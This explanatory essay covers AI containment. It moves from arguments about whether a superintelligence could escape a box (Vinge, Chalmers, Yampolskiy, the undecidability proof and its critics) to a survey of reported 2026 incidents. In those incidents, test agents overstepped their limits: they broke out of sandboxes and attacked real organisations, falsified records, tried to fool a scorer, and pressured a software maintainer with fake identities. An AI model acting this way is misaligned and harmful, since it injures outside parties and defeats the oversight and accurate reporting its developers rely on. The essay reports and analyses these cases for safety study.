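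A counterfactual oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, but someone could still use its honest answer to do harm, and the clerk could still misunderstand it. The design also depends on the box, because Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers and can't tamper with the automatic scoring. If it could tamper with the scoring, it could get full marks without predicting anything.

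## Is a more intelligent system bound to get out?

A counterfactual oracle is safe only if its box holds, and several writers doubt that any box could hold a superintelligence. Some argue that a very intelligent system could find a way out, while others have tried to prove mathematically that people could never know enough to contain it.

### Thinking a million times faster

An early argument comes from a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and still make safe use of their results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine living as prisoners in their own houses, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. His argument runs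 roughly like this:

1. The prisoner thinks far faster than the masters, so it has years to plan while they have minutes.
2. The masters keep the link open because they want its advice.
3. Given years to look, the prisoner will find advice that helps the masters and also happens to set it free.
4. So confinement will fail.

At a million to one, an hour for the masters is a million hours for the prisoner, or about 114 years.

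| Time for the masters | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 2 years |
| 1 hour | About 114 years |
| An eight-hour working day | About 913 years |
| 1 week | About 19,000 years |

The millionfold speedup is an assumption rather than an estimate, and a fast thinker still has to wait for information. If the data link carries 1,000 bits a second, a 24,000-bit page of text takes 24 seconds to arrive, which is about nine months of thinking time for the prisoner.

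Vinge also assumes that some piece of advice would both tempt the masters and free the prisoner. Such advice may well exist if the masters read long reports and act on them. But it may not if they accept only a yes or a no to questions they chose themselves, and 19,000 years of thought can't produce a message that the link doesn't allow. The argument is therefore much weaker when the prisoner's output is this restricted.

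Vinge worried more about "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, than about fast thinking, which he called "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. He also found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. Such a mind would presumably be harder to contain, but the house example is no evidence about it, because its prisoner and masters differ only in speed.

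He argued separately against building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe, he said, would make the machine less capable, and competition would then favour machines without them. This is a prediction about people, and it applies equally well to a strict box.

### A box that nobody can look into

The philosopher David Chalmers was more hopeful at first. The 2009 blog post *the leakproof singularity* reports his proposal, made in a talk, to develop AI inside simulated worlds. A "singularity" is a rapid rise to superintelligence, as each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers thought evolution in a simulated world was the most plausible way to reach superintelligence, and the safest, because people would control the simulation. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulated world.

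By 2010 he had concluded that a perfectly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. His reasoning was as follows:

1. An AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them somehow, and at a minimum they have to observe it.
2. Observing the simulated world lets some information out of it.
3. The people who receive this information can also give the AI access to the real world.
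4. A superintelligence that understands human psychology could work out what would persuade them to do so.
5. So if a superintelligence wants to leave, it almost certainly will.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they establish only that information gets out, not that the AI does. A researcher who learns only whether a simulated creature solved a maze has received information but has little reason to open the containment. The rest of the argument depends on the fourth step, and the AI-box experiments are weak evidence for it.

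Chalmers saw that the AI would need to know something about people, so he advised keeping information from leaking in as well. He said its designers should avoid talking to it, withhold human writing and remove any hint that somebody designed its world. He thought a superintelligence might still find hints they had missed. Developers of current models can't withhold human writing, because they train the models on enormous amounts of it.

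He did not recommend giving up on simulated worlds. He thought they could hold the early stages of human-level AI, and somewhat more capable systems, long enough for people to study them, and that starting in simulation was almost certainly safer than starting with robots.

### Containment as a temporary measure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a superintelligence into two classes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Capability control limits what the system can do, through methods such as boxes, tripwires and "stunting" (running it on poor hardware or giving it poor data). Motivation selection shapes what the system wants, which corresponds to alignment. Bostrom treated containment as a supplement to motivation selection, because people will eventually want a superintelligence to act in the world and will then depend on its motives. *Superintelligence Cannot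 be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) also reports his view that even restricting a system to a minimal communication channel can't fully guarantee safety.

Bostrom's claim is more moderate than Vinge's, because a box could work perfectly for as long as people used it and still be a supplement in Bostrom's sense.

Yampolskiy considers long-term confinement unlikely to succeed. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he also criticized researchers for trying to control highly capable machines without first showing that it can be done. He knew of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that it can. He deliberately considered the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argued that partial safety isn't enough when human survival is at stake.

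The lack of proof that a problem can be solved doesn't show that it is unsolvable, though it is fair to ask for evidence that it can be solved. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. The worst-case method is also little help in judging the systems that come first. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully check a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and many possible systems fall between that program and a self-improving superintelligence in capability.

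In 2012 Yampolskiy advised people never to let an AI out of its box. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, praises Yampolskiy's analysis of confinement but doubts this advice. Chalmers argues that someone will probably produce an unconfined AI sooner or later, so it would be better if the first one were benign. On this view, a developer with good evidence that its AI is aligned could make the world more dangerous by keeping it locked up.

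### What "undecidable" means

Alfonseca and colleagues make a stronger claim than any of these writers. They say they have proved mathematically that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof depends on a discovery that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

Some computer programs finish, or halt, and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts. A program that keeps adding one to a number, with no instruction to stop, never does. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. A perfect number is equal to the sum of the smaller numbers that divide it, as 6 is equal to 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians spent centuries looking for an odd perfect number without finding one or proving that none exists. It is therefore very hard to say whether a simple program that checks the odd numbers in order, and stops only if it finds a perfect one, will ever halt.

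Turing proved that no general method can settle every such case. The method would have to take any program and any input, always finish, and always give the right answer.

Suppose a program, H, could correctly determine whether any program halts on any given input. We could then use H to build a second program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When Contrary is given its own code, H's output is therefore wrong whether it is yes or no, so H can't exist.

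A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single method answers every instance of it correctly. Many instances may still be easy, such as whether the countdown halts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues turn this result into one about harm. They write R for a program and D for its input, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world. They then proceed in steps:

1. Suppose there is a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it wouldn't.
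2. Take any program T and any input I. T only computes, cut off from the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Build a program called HaltHarm(T, I). It runs T on I. If that ever finishes, it runs a routine called HarmHumans(), which does some definite harm in a finite time.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it never reaches the harmful routine. So Harm returns TRUE for HaltHarm exactly when T halts.
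5. Anyone who had Harm could therefore find out whether any program halts on any input. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm can't exist.

If T is the search for an odd perfect number, HaltHarm hurts people only if such a number exists. A perfect harm-checker would have to answer that old mathematical question before deciding whether to let the program run.

To get from harm to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Their strategy is a function, Control(R, D), that runs the program only if Harm returns FALSE. Since Harm can't exist, neither can a Control that always works, and they conclude that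 the containment problem is "incomputable".

They also use a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953, which extends Turing's result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. They infer that no general method could decide whether a program is intelligent, so people might not even recognise a superintelligence when it arrived.

### What the proof leaves open

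The mathematics is sound, but the theorem is narrower than the title implies. It shows that no single method can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless, whereas people building a box need to contain a particular system.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares checking programs for harm to proving mathematical statements. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, if a program prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, people can see what it does without a general harm-checker. Engineers have also used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, on software as complicated as an operating system.

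A checker may also reject any program it can't decide about. Suppose the firm in Leeds lets its invoice agent run a program only if the checker can prove that the program writes only to the invoice folder and stops within a million steps. The checker will reject some harmless programs, including any that need more than a million steps, but it will never approve a program that breaks either rule. Turing's result doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker is allowed to reject harmless programs. The definition of "containable" doesn't allow this, since it requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run.

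The published version of the paper partly concedes this, saying that people who accept approximate answers will still face an error rate that may be very small but is never zero. The checker in Leeds also makes errors, but only by rejecting programs that obey its two rules. However, it proves only that a program obeys those rules, and such a program can still put the wrong total on an invoice.

Another gap in the argument is that a barrier can work without anyone predicting what the system inside it will do. A fence stops a robot arm whatever its program does next. Lampson's rule of total isolation works on every program, including HaltHarm, without anyone having to analyse the program first. If HaltHarm runs on a computer that can't affect anything, nobody will be hurt even if it reaches its harmful routine. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this when they treat T as harmless because it is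 cut off from the world.

A totally isolated superintelligence is no use to anyone. As soon as people want its answers, somebody has to decide which answers are safe, and the question of harm returns. The question is narrower if the system only answers ten multiple-choice questions, because the list of possible answers is finite and undecidability is not a problem. Judging what each answer would lead to could still be extremely difficult, because it requires predicting the world.

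### Does a superintelligence have to run any program?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that the restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. People would want it to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need powerful sensors, a general programming language and the state of the world as its input.

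CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that surpassed people at every task they routinely face but didn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, and a machine that ran programs at random would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, able to carry out any program. CSER argues that we don't call people unpredictable in principle, even though they could in principle carry out any program by hand.

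Current agents partly support both sides. They write and run programs all day, which is close to the general ability that the theorem assumes. But each is a specific program, and the software around the agent can check it, limit how long it runs or refuse to run it. The model that writes the programs is harder to verify, because nobody wrote its weights line by line with a proof in mind, as engineers do with the code of a verified operating system. CSER doesn't claim that such systems will be predictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

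The 2016 paper also compares containment with a puzzle about "busy beavers", very simple imaginary computers that start with a blank tape, write as many symbols as possible and then halt. The best known machine with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rival machines remained unsettled. The paper argues that if people can't predict machines this small, they have little hope of predicting a superintelligence. However, in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the five-state record stands. The general question is still undecidable, but people have answered it for every five-state machine. Difficulty doesn't simply grow with size either, since an operating system is far larger than any five-state machine.

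The theorem is still a useful warning against relying on one AI to certify any other AI as safe. The 2016 paper notes that people already use billions of programs with no formal guarantee, and are confident for practical purposes that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. It questions whether the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. That doubt is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about learning machines, and the paper acknowledges that computability theory can't settle the matter.

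According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca said the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever builds a human-level AI. He also expected that people could never fully control such an AI, and asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't, but prisons hold most of their inmates without controlling everything they do.

### Limits that intelligence can't remove

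RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater most directly challenge the idea that a superintelligence must escape. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, they argue that even it would have to obey the laws of physics and the mathematical limits on computing and information. They propose building safeguards on those limits, much as security engineers already do against human attackers. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and say that perfect containment may never exist. Their full report suggests that many existing safeguards against people might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

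In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add protection. They keep their keys offline, shield the equipment and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and is never reused.

A one-word message illustrates why the one-time pad is so strong. Alice and Bob toss a coin in private and both remember the result. If it lands heads, Alice will send her true answer to a yes-or-no question, and if it lands tails, she will send the opposite. AIvan intercepts the word "yes". The true answer is "yes" if the coin landed heads and "no" if it landed tails, and the word gives no clue about the coin. If AIvan had no idea of the answer beforehand, its chance of guessing right is still one half, however long it thinks.

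Ordinary codes rely on a weaker kind of limit. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tested a trillion trillion of them every second would need about 11 million years to try them all. But an ordinary code may have a flaw that makes most of this work unnecessary, and a superintelligence might find it. The one-time pad has no such flaw. It protects only the message, though, and only while the key stays secret, so Alice and Bob are the most promising targets.

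Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI might try to persuade or deceive people, but they argue that persuasion is never certain and that a failed attempt may give the AI away. They would make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by dividing a secret so that no one person holds all of it. These measures give much less protection if the same argument works on everyone involved.

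This example differs from containment because Alice and Bob are keeping an AI out of one conversation, not away from everything. Protecting the targets instead of containing the AI has the advantage that it would work against any developer's AI, including one that a criminal or a hostile government had deliberately set loose. But people would have to protect every dangerous target, from power stations and water supplies to weapons, while the AI would need to find only one they had neglected. Upgrading all of them could take years, and a rapidly improving AI might not leave that much time.

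Experience with real safeguards is also less encouraging than the coin example. Attackers of ordinary human intelligence have already defeated air gaps and other safeguards of the kind RAND recommends, so we can't assume these would hold against a more capable attacker. The mathematical limit on a one-time pad is certain, but the claim that it holds for a particular office, with its people and equipment, is an engineering claim and can be wrong.

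### Where intelligence helps and where it doesn't

More intelligence helps a system find things that already exist, such as a mistake in a program or an argument that a particular person would accept. It doesn't give the system information that never reached it or make physical processes run faster.

| What a contained system might need | Would more intelligence help? |
|---|---|
| A fault in the sandbox software | Yes, if there is a fault |
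| A keeper's agreement | Probably, though no argument works on everyone |
| The result of a six-week drug trial | Partly, because a prediction may be good but only the trial can confirm it |
| A key that somebody chose at random | No, unless a copy or a clue is within reach |
| A connection through a cable that isn't there | No, but a person could plug one in |

At Vinge's speed, the six-week drug trial would take 115,000 years of the system's time. The system could use those years to consider every possible result in detail, but it would not learn the actual result any sooner than anyone else.

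The first two rows give reason to take the pessimists seriously. Real containers consist largely of software and people, and both have faults that nobody has listed. Containers may be especially weak where two barriers meet. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, argue that developing containment measures separately will leave uncontrolled gaps between them, through which an AI might leak. They didn't test any containers, but their worry matches ordinary experience in computer security.

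A container that works for one system could therefore be useless for a more capable one. This is why Babcock and colleagues value even a temporary container. One that will fail against a superintelligence can still stop a less capable system from doing damage, and tests inside it may reveal a fault while there is time to correct it.

The case for waiting until a system has escaped is weaker. In another RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* advises developing the necessary tools long before a crisis, but leaves open whether any practical safeguard could constrain a superintelligence.

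Vinge didn't mention that the keepers in his example can also control how fast their prisoner thinks, because they own the computer. Chalmers pointed out that if the AIs in a simulated world had undesirable properties, people could slow that world down while working on different AIs in other simulated worlds. If the keepers ran Vinge's prisoner at a thousandth of its speed, each of their hours would give it about six weeks to think instead of 114 years. They would also have to wait a thousand times longer for its advice.

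## What happened when laboratories relied on containment in 2026?

In 2026, several organisations relied on containment for AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence, which nobody has yet had to contain. Much of what happened is now public.

Most of the cases arose during tests of hacking ability. Testers set up a practice target on a private network, hide a piece of text called a flag on it, and tell an agent to break in and retrieve the flag. Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards against hacking, so they rely on the network's isolation to confine the attack to the practice target.

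The table separates cases where an agent got past a working barrier from cases where the barrier was missing from the start, because only the former are evidence about how strong the barriers are.

| Date (2026) | Who ran the system | What the isolation was for | Did a working barrier fail? | Consequence | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Holding a model that researchers had told to try to get out | Yes | The model emailed a researcher | The researcher who received the email |
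| May to July | OpenAI | Keeping agents off the internet and apart from one another | Yes, more than one | Agents broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, on 19 and 20 July |
| From January | Anthropic, in tests built by the firm Irregular | Keeping agents off the internet | No, a connection was open by mistake | Agents broke into outside organisations' systems in four incidents | Anthropic, in July and August |
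| May | Google, in a test run by Irregular | Keeping the agent off the internet | No, for the same reason | The agent entered three companies' systems | Irregular told the laboratories in late July |
| Disclosed by September | Meta, in a test linked to Irregular | Keeping the agent inside the test | No, according to Meta | Few details are public | Irregular, as above |
| 25 to 28 July | UK AI Security Institute | Protecting the institute's own systems, with internet access left on | No, the sandbox held | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm | The institute, on 28 July |
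| 20 September | OpenAI, in a training run | Keeping an agent inside its sandbox | Yes, according to a lawsuit | The agent contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI, within minutes |
| 20 October | Trajectory Labs | Later in the experiment, keeping agents on a copy of a website | Yes, for some agents | Agents tried to break into the real site | Epoch AI, which owns the site |

In the April test, Anthropic told a model called Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox. Gold reports in CNN's *What went wrong* that the model succeeded and then emailed an Anthropic researcher, which it wasn't supposed to be able to do. The test showed this sandbox was too weak for this model, but it couldn't show whether a model would try to leave without being asked. By May, OpenAI's agents were already trying to leave unprompted.

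### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. The sandboxes had very limited network access so that agents could install software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents got around the controls from 8 July by exploiting previously unknown faults in supporting software.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The network controls then blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, but the agent later got past them.

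Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions over five days. A supervisor reading one action every 30 seconds would have needed about 147 hours to read them all.

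Agents also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had administrator control of a cluster of its research computers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
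|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this at about that time |
| 26 and 27 June | Agents took control of a shared internal service, and a security alert followed | Staff on call investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity made the service fail, and another alert followed | Staff took the service offline, fixed the faults they had found and resumed tests on 7 July |
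| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified attacker had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | A further alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

Fifty-four days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led to the discovery. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the people who handled the July alert didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI's supervisors therefore failed mainly at understanding what they had seen. The alerts worked at least twice before the attack, and people with the authority to stop the tests looked into them.

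OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some stolen credentials cancelled and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had been responding to the same attack as its target.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the tests had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 3.5 per cent of the agents took part, but even a low rate of misconduct can produce a large attack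 when a company runs that many agents at once.

The agents' apparent motive was a more complicated version of the *Mario* player's. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check where flags came from, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

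Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. Containment includes ensuring that observers see accurate information, so the falsification was a containment failure separate from the break-in.

Their inquiry had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that they were asked to look only at the days around the attack. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May and June.

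### One testing firm and four AI companies

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says a misunderstanding between the two companies left some test machines connected to the internet. Claude's instructions said there was no connection.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. According to Anthropic's later, fuller assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

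In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing its records after OpenAI's disclosure. It began on 23 July, identified all three by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

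The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, contained a break-in. This isn't the failure rate of Anthropic's isolation, because the connection may actually have been open in fewer runs, and the post doesn't include the number. If it was open in only 600, for example, a break-in occurred in one connected run in a hundred.

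The search had also missed some runs with internet access. When Anthropic checked those in August, it found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found nothing else of similar severity. This makes a large undiscovered incident at Anthropic less likely, although the company again relied on its own model to judge the records.

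In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal article revealed it. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Gemini reportedly took no information.

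In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google says it did not announce the breaches because Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage, so its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after entering other people's systems, when the isolation had already failed. Its restraint may also be unreliable. When Anthropic reran its own research model from earlier points in the incident where that model had stopped, it continued the attack in most reruns.

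Meta and OpenAI also disclosed cases linked to Irregular's tests. Meta said its model had neither escaped from a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced cyberattack. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side, and that it had told every affected laboratory in late July. Anthropic had contacted Irregular about the problems on 27 July, so Google and Meta may have learned of their cases only because Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents.

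### When the internet was on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access to test what they could do with the tools a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* therefore states that the incident was not a sandbox escape. The sandbox was meant to protect the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to attack those.

AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, or 8.2 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent if the runs are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is greater, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The percentage measures how often agents misbehaved when they could reach the internet, and can't be used to estimate how often they would escape from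 a sealed environment.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent's sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

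AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, a far faster response than OpenAI's. But the misconduct had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the test itself. AISI found no evidence of real harm but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance. On the day AISI published its findings, Axios reported that a second outside tester had found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had tried to compromise other organisations' systems.

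### From September to November

OpenAI had tightened its isolation by the time of the next incident. A lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports the allegation that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers intervened. If so, the new monitoring had cut detection time from weeks to minutes, and most of the remaining delay came from people deciding what to do.

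California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 such incidents public. The complaint cites activity involving Australian government websites as one of these incidents. The figure doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded, and no court has tested the claims.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents a task it knew was impossible: obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, supposedly from a benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says the agents probed Epoch AI's live website for confidential information and impersonated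 its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents got back to the real one.

Epoch AI noticed the activity and recorded 36,411 requests in three hours to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The evidence is second-hand and the instructions were unusually forceful, so the case is a poor guide to how the same model would behave in ordinary work.

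On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone unauthorised, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts, so no barrier failed. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

These cases can't show how often containment fails, because nobody knows how many runs succeeded or how many failures remain hidden. Google's case took four months to become public, and Anthropic found its own only by searching old records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation behind the Hugging Face inquiry, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and let independent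 researchers investigate the worst.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

Some writers see the incidents as ordinary computing mistakes. In *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, Jane McCallion, managing editor of the trade magazine ITPro, calls forgetting to lock down an environment "prosaic". She advises businesses to check their settings regularly, and suggests that OpenAI's agents may have left notes for one another because that was part of the task.

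McCallion is right about how the agents in Irregular's tests got onto the internet. Anthropic believes that isolating the test machines as intended would have prevented those incidents. McCallion's explanation fits OpenAI's July incident less well, because OpenAI had not intended those agents to communicate, and they got past working controls through previously unknown faults. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points instead to the missed warnings, which may be the mistake OpenAI could most easily have avoided.

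An open connection also doesn't explain what an agent does once it is online. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. In a later assessment, it said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to two forms of misalignment: recklessness in pursuing a task, and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue.

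Anthropic supports the new view with experiments. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original incident, adding evidence that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

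In a simulated version of a faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. They acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems. The experiments are still better evidence than the models' own explanations, and they are more credible because they count against Anthropic's first account of itself.

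CyberScoop reports that OpenAI similarly judged its own agents' breach of Hugging Face to be a failure of alignment as much as of security. Some of the agents had written that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, or probably unauthorised, and then joined in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told CNN there was now evidence that misaligned systems "will essentially commit crimes, unless there are strong safeguards in place".

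Impossible or badly specified tasks seem to have contributed in many of these cases. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to real companies after failing to reach its fictional target. Some of AISI's instructions misled agents into believing that they had to go beyond the exercise to succeed, though other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Fixing faulty tasks should prevent some incidents, but users will still give agents impossible tasks by accident.

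The explanations are compatible, because each incident needed both a route out and an agent that would use it. In a personal blog post, *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sensibly distinguishes cases where agents found a hole from cases where people left a connection open. But he goes too far when he says the walls of OpenAI's sandbox held, since agents took over the virtual machines around it.

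### Was the isolation ever strict?

Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told CNN that OpenAI's sandbox was not completely cut off from the network. She thinks companies should isolate risky tests more aggressively, even if that means "flying engineers out to a data center" to connect to the machines there. McCallion also suggests that OpenAI should perhaps have air-gapped such a capable model.

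None of the published accounts describes a system behind a complete air gap. OpenAI's sandboxes had a limited connection for installing software, Irregular's test machines had an open one by mistake, and AISI provided one on purpose. In the other cases too, an agent sent something over a network to an outside computer or person, which required a connection.

The incidents are strong evidence against trusting a partly connected sandbox to hold a capable agent that has been told to hack. They provide almost no evidence about air gaps, which nobody reported testing. A complete air gap would probably have stopped the break-ins, but it would also have made AISI's exercise impossible, because the institute was testing what the models could do with internet access.

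## How reliable are several barriers together?

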